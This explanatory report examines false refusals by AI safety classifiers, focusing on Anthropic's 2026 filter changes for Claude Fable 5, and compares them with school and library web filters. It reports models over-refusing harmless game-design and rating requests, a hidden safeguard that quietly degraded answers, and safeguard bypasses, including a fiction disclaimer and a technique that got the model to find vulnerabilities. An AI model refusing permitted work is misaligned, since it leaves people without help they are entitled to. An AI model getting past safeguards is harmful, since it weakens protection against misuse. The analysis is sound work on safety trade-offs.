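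Claude Fable 5 rejected four of the prompts as "violative cyber content". Two were for puzzles, one for a system of rules, and one for a storyline to fit an existing framework. The researchers considered all four harmless and tried them several times, with the same result. GPT Image 2, an image generator from OpenAI, refused to draw a map for an escape from a mental hospital.

The benchmark's prompt counts give a rough estimate of how much of the work this affected. Each of the original 15 tasks has four prompts. Eleven tasks call for text or code (44 prompts), and two call for still images (eight prompts).

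| Model | Refused | Prompts in the original tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 4 | 44 | About 9% |
| GPT Image 2 | 1 | 8 | About 13% |

The 2025 and 2026 versions added five tasks. Including their prompts would lower Fable 5's share, because all four refusals came from the original tasks.

Neither percentage is a good estimate of what users experience. Eight attempts, with one refusal, are too few to say much about image generators. The 44 text prompts are not a random sample of creative requests, and even if they were, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%. Game puzzles often involve codes, locks and getting into places without permission, which a classifier might mistake for hacking. Koenitz and colleagues don't establish that this happened, but a poet who never writes about such things could have a much lower rate. The 9% is also not comparable with the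 fewer than 5% of sessions that Anthropic reported at Fable 5's launch, because one session can contain many prompts.

The researchers eventually got the refused requests through. Sometimes trying again was enough, and in other cases they had to add a statement that the content was fictitious. That is a small inconvenience for someone who knows to do it, but a writer who takes the first refusal as final would lose the work.

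But an attacker can make the same statement. If a developer defends against this by giving such statements less weight, the honest game designer loses the workaround too.

The same filters can also block a writer's request for feedback on finished work. Koenitz and colleagues used another Anthropic model, Claude Sonnet 5, to judge the results. It twice refused to rate a puzzle written by Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the researchers kept the ratings from an older Claude model.

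Fable 5 still finished second in the benchmark's overall ranking. The ranking measures the quality of a model's output, including output produced after the researchers reworded a prompt, so the scores don't show the refusals.

### Refusals that have nothing to do with danger

A count of refused creative requests can include many refusals that changing the safety filters would not prevent. *ChatGPT Is Now Refusing Requests To Write In Famous Authors' Styles* (Moon, July 2026) reported that ChatGPT had been declining to imitate well-known writers, both living and dead. Copyright is the most likely reason, since a pastiche of a famous novelist puts nobody in danger. These requests are harmless in safety terms, and refusing them is a real loss to someone writing a parody. But the refusals are probably meant to avoid legal trouble, so they would continue even if stylistic attacks stopped.

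Other refusals come from a model's attempt to be accurate. In the GenAI4IDN benchmark, one prompt concerned a player character with a childhood fear of bananas. The task was to invent material, but a model replied that it could not identify such a game and declined to make things up. Similar prompts initially produced very low scores from several reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The researchers fixed the refusals by telling the models to act as narrative designers inventing new material.

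A model sometimes fails to answer without refusing. On two of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 5 at its highest setting used its entire output allowance on reasoning and delivered nothing. An automated test that treated every missing answer as a refusal would count these as excessive caution, when the remedy was to reduce the model's reasoning.

The Reddit complaints also mix different causes. One user could not get a picture of Batman and Catwoman getting married but did get one of Nightwing and Starfire, also comic-book characters. That looks like inconsistent protection of copyrighted characters. A block on a violent scene from a medieval story has more to do with safety, and the horror writer's problem would need a different fix from the Batman fan's.

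### Harmless verse before and after hardening

None of these studies measured whether defending a model against stylistic attacks makes it refuse more harmless poems. They tested scripts, plot summaries, jokes and game designs, but none reported a separate refusal rate for verse. None tested the same system with the same creative requests before and after a developer strengthened its defenses. The attack studies used verse, but all their requests were harmful.

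The closest evidence is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that one model refused harmless requests less often when words such as "poetic" were added, which suggests that models could refuse verse less often than prose before they are hardened against stylistic attacks. The wrapper experiment by Bosco and Srinivasan suggests that a badly trained detector could flag nearly all verse. The result for any real product would depend on how its developer hardened it, and the only way to find out is to send the system the same harmless poems, and plain-prose versions of them, before and after the change.

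That missing comparison also limits what the 2026 refusals can show. Fable 5 classified the four game-design prompts as cyber content, so the refusals probably came from a filter that Anthropic had built to stop hacking. The prompts were not in verse, and nothing suggests that a defence against poetry was involved.

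## What happened when a developer tightened its filters and then loosened them?

In 2026 Anthropic tightened the filters on Claude Fable 5, then loosened them, and published figures for several of the changes. The filters are safety classifiers that screen for dangerous subjects, mainly hacking and biology, and for attempts to copy the model. None targets verse or fiction, so the case is only an analogy for defending models against stylistic attacks. But it is the best-documented recent example of a developer balancing false refusals against safety in a widely used product.

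### A cautious launch

The classifiers at the June launch covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, a guide for software developers, that the company had tuned them "first for robustness". The company later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) that it had gone further in biology and deliberately blocked almost every question.

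The developer argued that waiting for a better filter would have been worse. A filter that could tell medical research from weapons research would take weeks or months to build, and nobody could have used the new model until then. With a crude filter, everyone outside biology got the new model at once. Biologists got Claude Opus 4.8, which they could already use, so they missed an improvement but kept what they had. Poets would be worse off if a developer hardened a model they already relied on.

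The filters did well against attackers. Anthropic paid outside researchers to look for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours, though the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. Another outside tester sent single-message requests for help with cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of the requests.

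### What "under 5% of sessions" measures

At launch, Anthropic reported that fallbacks occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. This fallback rate can be very different from the false-refusal rate because it includes correct flags. The table shows two hypothetical sets of 10,000 sessions with the same fallback rate.

| | Mostly mistaken flags | Mostly correct flags |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with a fallback | 450 | 450 |
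| Harmful sessions, all flagged | 50 | 400 |
| Harmless sessions flagged | 400 | 50 |
| All harmless sessions | 9,950 | 9,600 |
| Fallback rate | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| False-refusal rate | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Anthropic did not say how many of the real flags were mistakes. Most of the biology flags probably were, since the company had chosen to block nearly the whole subject and few people who ask about biology want to make a weapon.

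The figure is also hard to interpret because it counts sessions rather than requests. If every session contained 20 requests and flags fell at random, a 5% session rate would mean the classifiers flagged only about 0.26% of requests. But one flag can affect later answers too. In Anthropic's own apps, the conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, according to the help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Switching back may not help, because the flagged request is still in the conversation and can trigger the filter again. When several AI agents work together in a session of the programming tool Claude Code, only the flagged sub-agent moves to the weaker model.

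The classifiers check everything the model reads, including uploaded files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations, so the user may not have typed the words that caused the flag. A novelist who uploads a manuscript about an epidemic and asks whether chapter three drags could get a fallback because of something in chapter nine.

An average can also hide a small group of users who trigger the filters constantly. If one user in 25 had a fallback in every session and nobody else had any, the average would be 4%, assuming everyone used the model equally often. Something like this seems to have happened to people working in the blocked subjects. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told the trade publication CSO that Fable 5 had passed his routine defensive work, including intrusion detection and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8.

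Tests by outside organisations in June showed how much the rate depended on the material. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the newsletter The Batch, collected their results:

| Tester or test | Material | Share refused or passed to Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis | Ten tests of useful work | About 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks for AI agents | About 35% |
| Vals AI | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Nearly 100% |

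When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, Fable 5's overall score barely moved, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its score on a test of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. Someone who looked only at the overall score would have missed the problem. Benchmarks contain far more hard science than ordinary conversations do, so these scores are not estimates of what most users experienced.

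The higher score on the science test came from letting Opus 4.8 answer the questions Fable 5 would not, so the fallback removed most of the harm on exam questions. It may help less with longer work. On Agents' Last Exam, the pass rate was 22.8% for tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% for tasks it had to hand over midway. Some of that gap could come from differences between the tasks in the two groups.

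### Hidden safeguards

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that Anthropic had mentioned only in the system card. When it detected a request for help with developing the most advanced language models, it made the model less effective without notifying the user. After two days of protest, Anthropic promised to make the safeguard visible by switching flagged requests to Opus 4.8 with a notice, as it did for flagged requests about hacking or biology.

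The software developer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's explanation for hiding the safeguard. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden one can have a narrower target, which had let Anthropic release the model quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic said it had made the wrong trade-off and apologised.

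The reasoning behind the original decision is sound but limited. An attacker who sees a refusal can keep rewording the request until one version gets through, so a developer may have to block many harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. If the attacker can't tell whether the safeguard has acted, rewording is mostly guesswork, and the developer can block fewer harmless requests. The spokesperson who apologised to Fortune (2026) also warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers to meet new threats.

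However, users had no way to check the claim about "very few false positives", since a hidden downgrade looks like an ordinary bad answer. That would be a particular problem for writers, because a comedian who gets ten flat jokes can't tell whether a safeguard interfered or the model just isn't funny, whereas a programmer can run code and see that it fails. If the fallback is visible, the writer at least knows to rephrase the request, complain or use another tool. Researchers can also count visible fallbacks, so a developer that makes its safeguards visible may appear to refuse more than one that hides them.

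Anthropic later began charging for some blocked requests as another way to discourage probing. At launch, users paid nothing for a request that a classifier blocked before the model produced any output. By September, they paid if the block came from the classifier for biology, distillation or language-model development. Anthropic said it chose these three because they had the lowest false-positive rates. This implies that the cybersecurity classifier had a higher rate, though the help page gives no figures. When one of the three blocks a harmless request by mistake, the user now pays for that request.

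### Tightening after a bypass

Three days after the launch, the US government put export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had to cut off foreign nationals. Because it could not quickly verify which users were foreign nationals, it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get past Fable 5's safeguards and make it find software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability.

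Fable 5 returned on 1 July with an additional classifier trained to block the technique the Amazon researchers had used. Anthropic wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the classifier stopped the technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The company did not say how much more often.

According to Anthropic, the technique had not been very dangerous. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the exploit demonstration. The technique had only gotten past the classifiers in what Anthropic calls the safety margin, which covers requests that they block even though the requests are probably harmless.

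A safety margin is a range of harmless requests that a developer's classifiers refuse because they are close to dangerous ones. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers obtains something harmless, and the developer has time to repair the gap before anyone reaches the dangerous material. Fable 5's margin was wider than that of any earlier Anthropic model. The false refusals inside a margin are deliberate, so a more accurate classifier would not remove them unless the developer also narrowed the margin. A margin for verse would mean refusing poems about poisoners as well as poems that ask for a poison recipe, so that an attacker who got slightly past the filter would obtain only a harmless poem.

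The danger of the technique alone doesn't seem to justify the July change, because it gave programmers more false flags and blocked something that weaker models could do. But Anthropic also had to satisfy a government that had already made it withdraw the product, and losing Fable 5 was worse for programmers than some extra fallbacks. A developer could come under similar pressure after a well-publicised poetry attack and block more than the attack's danger justified.

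### The August rewrite

The largest documented loosening came on 7 August, when Anthropic announced that a new biology classifier had reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Users could now ask Fable 5 to interpret lab results, explain symptoms or teach them biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback, but by then flagged biology requests went to the newer Claude Opus 5.

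Anthropic first rewrote the classifier's constitution, the written rules that define which content it should flag. The rewrite took several weeks and described the permitted uses in detail. Anthropic asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on it, then used the new rules to produce new training data, retrained the classifier and tested it.

The new rules matter because a classifier can only learn distinctions that are in its training labels. If the labels mark nearly all biology as forbidden, a question about a blood test and a question about growing a pathogen both count as things to block, and training won't teach even a capable classifier to tell them apart. Once the rules permit the blood test question, the developer can write many examples of each kind to teach the difference. The harmless poems in the earlier example of a lopsided training set would likewise teach a classifier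 to tell harmless verse from harmful verse.

The 85% cut applies only to biology fallbacks, so how much a user benefits depends on what had been triggering the filters. It would remove 68% of a user's fallbacks if 80% of them had been about biology, but only 8.5% if 10% had been. Someone who asks mostly about symptoms or biology homework would notice a large change, while a programmer who mostly triggered the hacking filter would hardly notice any. Likewise, a developer can't assume that fixing one filter will help writers, because a different filter may have been stopping them.

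Anthropic said its August change would benefit everyday health questions, education and clinical work, but did not list fiction. A family drama about a cancer diagnosis probably became easier to write. A thriller set in a virology laboratory may still trigger a fallback, since virology stayed on the restricted list. The change would not have helped with the four rejected narrative-design prompts, which the cybersecurity classifier had probably blocked.

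### Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Programmers got a comparable improvement on 1 September, with Fable 5.1. In the summary of its announcement, *Made with Fable 5.1*, Anthropic claims 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity. In the detailed passage, it says Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session. Both figures describe the same change, but they measure different quantities, because interventions include correct flags as well as mistakes.

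Part of the reduction came from a policy change that allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities, though not to write code that exploits them. The technique that led to the July classifier had mostly consisted of finding vulnerabilities, so within two months Anthropic was permitting much of what it had tightened the filter to prevent. That was reasonable if the activity was never very dangerous, as Anthropic's tests in June suggested. But this part of the reduction doesn't show that the classifier had become better at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

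In the model's system card, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block". On that definition, a defender's harmless search for vulnerabilities was not a false positive while the rules prohibited it, even though it would count as a false refusal. A developer could therefore lower its false-positive rate just by prohibiting more subjects. But according to the system card, Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, so the improvement did more than reverse the July tightening. Its cybersecurity safeguards still trigger more often than those on Opus 5.

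The 85% figure for biology also changed meaning between announcements. In August it referred to biology fallbacks in general, but in September it referred to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower group that leaves out most professional research.

Fable 5.2 followed in November and blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026). Multiplying this figure with the earlier reductions would not give a valid total since June, because the figures cover different subjects, products and units.

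Meanwhile, some users of Anthropic's other models got stricter filters. Opus 5 does not switch to another model for biology questions. Its successor, Opus 5.5, is more capable in biology, so it has classifiers similar to Fable's, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The classifiers allow everyday health questions, but a writer who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 could have a virology scene handed to a less capable model for the first time.

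### Did the filters become more accurate?

A developer can reduce flags by raising a classifier's threshold, but this lets more harmful requests through. Retraining can instead improve the classifier so that it flags fewer harmless requests and still catches the harmful ones. The number of remaining fallbacks can't show whether the classifier improved or only had its threshold raised.

Anthropic could truthfully announce an 85% reduction in biology fallbacks whether or not its classifier still caught all the harmful requests it had caught before. If 980 of 1,000 fallbacks were mistakes and 20 were correct, an 85% reduction would leave 150. Those 150 might include all 20 harmful requests, which would make the classifier much more accurate without reducing safety. They might instead include only 8, and the stronger model would now answer the other 12.

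The share of harmful requests the filter stopped before and after the August and September changes would settle the matter, but the company announced the changes without giving those figures. In August it said only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. For Fable 5.1 it reported that tests by its own staff and outside organisations had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. That is reassuring about determined attackers, but it doesn't show what share of harmful requests the filter stops. Neither does Anthropic's assurance, reported by Pogorelec, that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

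The 30 June announcement of Fable 5's return had the opposite gap. It gave a catch rate for one technique but no figure for the extra false flags. When Anthropic reported the September changes on X, it said it had "improved our safeguards". According to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), this meant that users were less likely to trigger them.

There are still good reasons to think the biology classifier became more accurate. Anthropic rewrote its rules and retrained it, which would have been unnecessary if the company had only wanted to raise a threshold. The original filter was also so broad that it must have caught many harmless requests. If the new classifier stops everything harmful that the old one stopped, at least 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were false refusals.

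Anthropic has published both kinds of figure for a different safeguard. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), Fable 5 assessed the safety of each conversation after responding. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, which can be wrong. Even so, the same two figures for the old and new biology filters would have done much to show whether the August update made Fable 5 more accurate or only more permissive.

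## What did school and library filters block by mistake?

Anthropic loosened its filters in 2026 without publishing how much harmful material the new versions still caught. In 2002, researchers tested web filters for American schools and libraries at three levels of strictness, counting both the pornography the filters stopped and the harmless sites they blocked. Other researchers collected examples of the literature, art and health advice that filters had blocked by mistake. There is also evidence about how well it works to let people ask for a page to be unblocked. That remedy helped persuade the US Supreme Court to uphold compulsory filtering in libraries.

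### What the law requires and what filters do

The Children's Internet Protection Act of 2000 requires schools and libraries that accept federal money or discounts for internet access to install filters on all their computers, including those that adults use. *Internet Filters* (Heins, Cho and Feldman, 2006), a survey of filter research for the Brennan Center for Justice, points out that the Act covers only "visual depictions". The filters must block obscene images and child pornography and, on computers that minors use, images that are "harmful to minors". An image is "harmful to minors" only if it appeals to a prurient interest, is patently offensive for minors, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value for them. The Act therefore doesn't require a school to block any text, however explicit, or a nude by Picasso.

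Filters can't apply those definitions. *Expert Report of Benjamin Edelman* (2001), written for the lawyers challenging the Act, examined four leading products. None had a category that matched the legal terms, and none could block an offending image without blocking the whole page, including the text.

Most filters work from lists of web addresses sorted into categories. The filter company collects the addresses, for instance by searching for suspicious words or following links from known adult sites. Its software scans the pages for keywords and suggests categories such as "Nudity" or "Gambling", and an employee may check the result. The school or library then chooses which categories to block. Some filters also look for forbidden words in a page or search when the user requests it. A few block everything except a list of approved sites.

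Human review was limited. The filter company N2H2 had twelve reviewers and expected each to assess about 50 sites an hour. At that rate, all twelve could assess 4,800 sites in an eight-hour day if they did nothing else. The court that first heard the challenge to the Act found that 10,000 to 30,000 new pages entered the filter companies' queues each day. Reviewers often looked at only the front page before classifying an entire site, and the companies rarely rechecked a site.

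Keyword matching caused mistakes that no human reader would make. CYBERsitter blocked an Amnesty International report that "at least 21" people had been killed or wounded, because it contained the phrase "least 21". SurfWatch blocked the Archie R. Dykes Medical Library. Edelman found that two products classified a company that strips varnish from furniture as sexual, presumably because its web address was the-strippers.com.

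By 2001, some companies said they had replaced keywords with artificial intelligence. Edelman describes such a system as one that found patterns in the words of pages people had already classified, then applied those patterns to new pages. Modern safety classifiers learn similarly and can also react to single words. School filters still make this kind of mistake. *Inside America's School Internet Censorship Machine* reports that the filter on laptops from Albuquerque's public schools blocked children's searches for "suicide prevention", "latina" and "black man".

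### What each step in strictness cost

The best evidence on the trade-off comes from *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?* (Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, 2002), a University of Michigan study commissioned by the Kaiser Family Foundation, a health-policy charity. The researchers imitated the way teenagers search, running 24 searches on health topics and six for pornography. They sorted the results into 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 others. They also compiled a list of 586 leading health sites for teenagers, for a total of 3,053 health sites.

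The researchers tested six products common in schools and libraries, and one for home computers. InternetNews' *Study: Net Filtering Blocks Useful Content* (2002) names the six companies as N2H2, Websense, SurfControl, SmartFilter, 8e6 and Symantec. *See No Evil*, The Communication Initiative's summary of Kaiser's report, describes the three settings: the loosest blocked only pornography, the intermediate one copied the configuration of a statewide school network, and the strictest blocked any category that a school or library might plausibly choose.

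| Setting | What it was set to block | Pornographic sites blocked | Health sites blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loosest | Pornography only | 87% | 1.4% |
| Intermediate | Also subjects such as nudity, drugs and hate | 90% | 5% |
| Strictest | Also subjects such as tobacco, swimsuits and dating | 91% | 24% |

Moving from the loosest setting to the strictest raised the catch rate for pornography by 4 percentage points and the over-blocking of health sites by 22.6 points, or about 5.7 points of over-blocking for each extra point of catch rate. The first of the two steps added 1.2 points of over-blocking for each point gained, and the second added 19. The figure of 19 is rough because the published percentages are rounded, and the real gain from the second step could have been anything from almost nothing to 2 points. Even a 2-point gain would mean at least 9 points of over-blocking for each point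 gained.

The strictest filter setting blocked about 690 more health sites than the loosest, but only about 21 more pornographic ones, or roughly 33 health sites for each pornographic one. That ratio depends on the mix of sites in the test, and would be higher in a library where people look for health advice much more often than for pornography.

The last step blocked many more harmless pages for little gain because it added whole new subjects, such as tobacco, swimsuits and dating, which contain little pornography that the filter had missed. Lowering a safety classifier's threshold instead makes it flag less suspicious examples of the same kind of danger. The Kaiser figures are a better guide to what happens when a developer starts treating a whole new kind of material, such as all verse, as suspect, though the amount of harmless material blocked could be very different.

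Even the loosest setting blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up in searches such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay", compared with an average of 1.4% for all health sites. PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002) gives a range of 20% to 27% for those searches at the intermediate setting. A teenager with a question about contraception would therefore run into the filter more often than someone looking up diabetes.

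People on both sides of the argument could use these results. N2H2 called the study "a major victory" for filtering. Government Technology quotes Victoria Rideout, a Kaiser vice president who co-wrote the study, as saying that "a little filtering is probably OK". Kaiser published sexual health information itself and wanted to know how much of it filters blocked, so it had little reason to play the problem down. That makes the reassuring result for the loosest setting more believable. But only one of 20 school and library systems surveyed used that setting, according to InternetNews.

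A school could avoid far more mistakes by blocking fewer categories than by buying a better filter. At the loosest setting, the products blocked between 0.6% and 2.3% of health sites.

### Filters and the school curriculum

The following year, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF (2003), and the Online Policy Group tested how filters affected schoolwork. They used the wording of curriculum topics from California, Massachusetts and North Carolina as search terms, then checked 973,215 of the resulting pages against two filters, N2H2's Bess and SurfControl. Both groups opposed filtering and concluded that it damages children's education, but they published enough detail for readers to check how well the numbers support that conclusion.

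EFF (2003) found that schools would block between 0.5% and 5% of search results at the least restrictive settings in common use. The averages in its results section are a little lower, from 0.28% for SurfControl's basic categories to 3.24% for Bess. The strictest setting blocked about 70%, but few schools are likely to have used it. It required turning on every SurfControl category, including some that customers might use to allow pages instead of blocking them.

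The study found that for every page the filters blocked as advertised, they blocked at least one inappropriately. At least half of the blocks were therefore mistakes, but that doesn't mean the filters blocked half of all harmless pages. Heins and colleagues repeat an example from Resnick, one of the Kaiser researchers, that shows the difference. In it, there are 100 acceptable sites and 100 bad ones. One filter blocks 99 of each, and another blocks one of each. Half of the blocks are mistakes in both cases, but the first filter blocks 99% of the acceptable sites and the second only 1%.

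Bess blocked 3.24% of the pages in the test, and at least half of those blocks were mistakes, so it wrongly blocked at least 1.6% of all the pages. The true figure depends on what counts as a mistake. In a sample of 294 blocked pages, the researchers found only 3 that a court would probably have required a school to block under the Act. By that standard, nearly all of Bess's blocks were unnecessary, or about 3.2% of all the pages. But a school can block more than the Act requires, and it may have had good reason to keep some of the other 291 pages from children.

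Bess blocked pages about the arts and English two to three times as often as pages about mathematics:

| Subject | California | Massachusetts | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arts | 3.10% | 5.46% | 4.02% |
| English | 3.10% | 5.12% | 3.61% |
| Mathematics | 1.43% | 1.77% | 1.87% |

These figures include correct blocks as well as mistakes. One likely reason for the gap is Bess's "Recreation/Entertainment" category, which could easily include theatre, music and storytelling. Bess put a school's page of literary terms in that category and classified Colorado's teaching standards for theatre as pornography. SurfControl blocked much less of everything at its usual settings, and in California it treated English and mathematics almost alike. So the subjects themselves don't explain the whole gap, and how a company defines its categories can put creative work at a disadvantage.

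In one East Coast high school, the Bess filter blocked 32% of the pages for the topic "write or dictate short poems" and 42% of those for comedy. These figures are weak evidence. The search for "dating" returned only 50 pages, and if the poetry search returned as many, the 32% would be 16 pages. Curriculum wording also makes a poor search term. The researchers suspected that a lesson on keeping hands clean had a high block rate because the search found an Alanis Morissette song called "Hands Clean".

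### Blocked books, pictures and sex education

Heins and colleagues report that SmartFilter blocked Shakespeare's complete plays, *Moby Dick* and the Declaration of Independence. X-Stop blocked searches for Dorothy Allison's novel *Bastard Out of Carolina* and Edward Lear's nonsense poem "The Owl and the Pussy-Cat" because both titles contained words on its blocklist.

Filters also blocked visual art. The first edition of the survey, the National Coalition Against Censorship's *Internet Filters* (2001), reports that they blocked sites about Georgia O'Keeffe and Vincent van Gogh and the home pages of four photography galleries. A 2001 test for Australia's broadcasting regulator found that one strict filter blocked about 95% of the pornographic sites and about 60% of those devoted to art and photography. Not all of those blocks were errors, because the strict setting was meant to block nudity.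 Some categories in the test also contained only about 20 sites.

Another filter in the Australian test, EyeGuard, analysed images instead of words. It blocked about 80% of the pornographic sites and 65% of the art and photography sites. Heins and colleagues explain that it reacted to any sufficiently large picture with colours close to white skin, including ordinary faces and desert scenes. It missed black-and-white pornography. EyeGuard detected colours that often appear in pornography, much as a badly trained safety classifier might detect verse instead of harmful content.

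Filters also blocked sex education when they were supposed to block only pornography. Bess blocked two Princeton University pages about contraception, a page on safer sex and three sites about breast cancer. AOL's setting for young teenagers blocked a sex-education site written by teenagers and hosted by Rutgers University.

Edelman assembled the largest single collection, 6,777 pages that at least one of the four filtering products blocked by mistake. He started from Yahoo's directory of websites and looked for pages that Yahoo and the filters had classified very differently, then used Google to find related pages. Yahoo listed 784 of the pages under Arts. Only 398 of the pages were blocked by all four products, and the overlap would probably have been larger if the pages had been close to pornography.

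None of these lists can show how common the mistakes were. Edelman was looking for errors, and lawyers for the plaintiffs paid him and advised him on which sites to include. In an earlier case, David Burt, a witness defending a library's use of X-Stop, chose 50 provocative but legal sites and found that the filter allowed 92% of them, including all ten sites of fine-art nudes and all ten about safe sex. Ten sites is a tiny sample. Both experts could have been right, because a filter that allows most art can still make thousands of mistakes across the web.

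Heins and colleagues argue that lists of mistakes are more useful than error rates, because a reader who loses one page about a subject may not find the same thing on another. This is especially true of literature, where another novel about a whale can't replace *Moby Dick*. But a school deciding how strict to make its filter still needs the rates, because a list of mistakes doesn't show how much the filter blocked correctly.

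### School filters now

Most of those products are more than twenty years old, but the problem persists. The Markup, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained filter records from 16 school districts in 11 states for *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024). Together, the filters logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month.

That figure is a poor measure of over-blocking. Many blocks affected only a single element on a page, such as an advertisement, which a student might never notice. Games and social media were among the most frequently blocked categories, and pornography did not reach the top ten in any district. The Markup explains in *How We Investigated Web Censorship in Schools* (2024) that the records also include guests on school networks, who often get stricter filtering than students. It did not choose the districts at random, and sent its first requests to the 15 districts that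 had banned the most library books.

Individual cases are better evidence of how filters affect schoolwork. A student in Missouri could not open analyses of *The Odyssey* for a language arts class. Another student, working on literary criticism of *Jane Eyre*, had to find the text on her phone, paste it into a shared document and open that on her school laptop. In Georgia, a filter blocked videos about Picasso, including an analysis of *Guernica*.

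Elizabeth Tyree, a teacher in West Texas, wanted her students to compare Emily Dickinson's letters with her poems, according to The Markup's *Online Censorship in Schools Leaves Teachers in the Lurch Too* (2024). The only free copy of the letters she could find online was at the Internet Archive, a digital library that her district blocked. The district refused her request to unblock it because the site also hosts adult material, and she had to change the entire project.

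*Online Censorship In Schools Is 'More Pervasive' Than Expected, New Data Shows* (The Markup, 2025) reports on a survey of teachers and students across the United States by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group. About 70% of both teachers and students said filters get in the way of schoolwork. Three-quarters of the teachers also said students use workarounds to reach the unfiltered internet, so the filters don't reliably keep students away from what the school wants to block.

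The 70% is a share of people, not pages, so the filters' error rate could still have been low. If a filter wrongly blocked a random 2% of the pages students needed, a student who opened 60 pages would have a 70% chance of finding at least one blocked. A writer who sends an AI model dozens of requests for a single story can likewise have one wrongly refused even if the model's error rate is low.

Filtering also affects some students more than others. In an earlier survey by the same group, 62% of teachers in high-poverty schools said that filtering can make assignments harder to complete, compared with 50% in schools with less poverty. A student with a phone and a home connection can get around a block more easily than one who depends on the school's computers.

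### The right to have a page unblocked

The American Library Association, the American Civil Liberties Union and others challenged the Act's library rules in 2001, but nobody challenged its rules for schools. A three-judge federal court agreed with the challengers. It found that filters wrongly blocked tens of thousands of pages, and that libraries had less restrictive ways to deal with pornography, such as internet-use rules and staff supervision.

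In June 2003 the Supreme Court reversed that decision in *United States v. American Library Association*. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four of the nine justices, compared filtering to a librarian's choice of which books to buy, and reasoned that a government that pays for internet access may limit what it pays for. He thought the Act had dealt with any constitutional problem caused by filters blocking harmless pages by mistake, because it let a library turn off the filter when an adult asked.

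Because four votes are not a majority, the result depended on Justices Anthony Kennedy and Stephen Breyer, who wrote separately. Heins and colleagues report that both relied on the unblocking provisions. Kennedy added that if a library failed to unblock pages on request, or otherwise burdened adults' searches, someone could challenge how the Act worked there in a new case. The law therefore survived partly because the justices expected that adults could easily get the filters' mistakes corrected.

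The three dissenters, John Paul Stevens, David Souter and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, doubted that. They said that asking involved delays and other burdens, and that the Act left unblocking to the library's discretion. Souter also rejected the comparison with choosing books. He thought filtering was more like "buying an encyclopedia and then cutting out pages".

Later evidence partly supports the dissenters. In a 2004 sample of about 50 libraries, 64% would turn off the filter on request, but fewer than 20% would do so for minors as well as adults. When the ACLU surveyed Rhode Island's libraries, more than a third of the directors said they did not tell visitors that they could have the filter turned off, or even that there was one. A reader who doesn't know about the filter may assume a blocked page doesn't exist. Twice, a librarian in Providence refused to unblock a page the filter had blocked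 by mistake and questioned the researcher about its subject.

The software could make unblocking difficult even for a willing librarian. Edelman found that allowing one user to see one page in Cyber Patrol meant creating an exception in a complicated control panel. A mistake could unblock or block the entire internet. Exceptions did not expire when the user left, so the librarian had to remember to remove them. The filter might also still block pictures that the page loaded from other servers.

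Students have even less chance of getting a page unblocked. Of the 16 districts in The Markup's investigation, three let students ask directly, three let them ask through a teacher, and ten had no process for students.

A filter's mistakes can do much less harm if people have a practical way to get them fixed. Resnick, Hansen and Richardson (2004), in *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software*, accept that some errors are inevitable and recommend easy appeals, quick overrides and corrections. If Tyree could have had the Dickinson letters unblocked before her class began, she would have lost a few minutes instead of a project.

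### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Filters block pages that already exist, so the student working on *Jane Eyre* could still read the criticism on her phone. When an AI model refuses to write a poem, there is no copy to find elsewhere, but the writer can rephrase the request, try another model or write the poem without help. A filter also keeps a page's author from reaching a reader, whereas a refusal mainly affects the person who asked.

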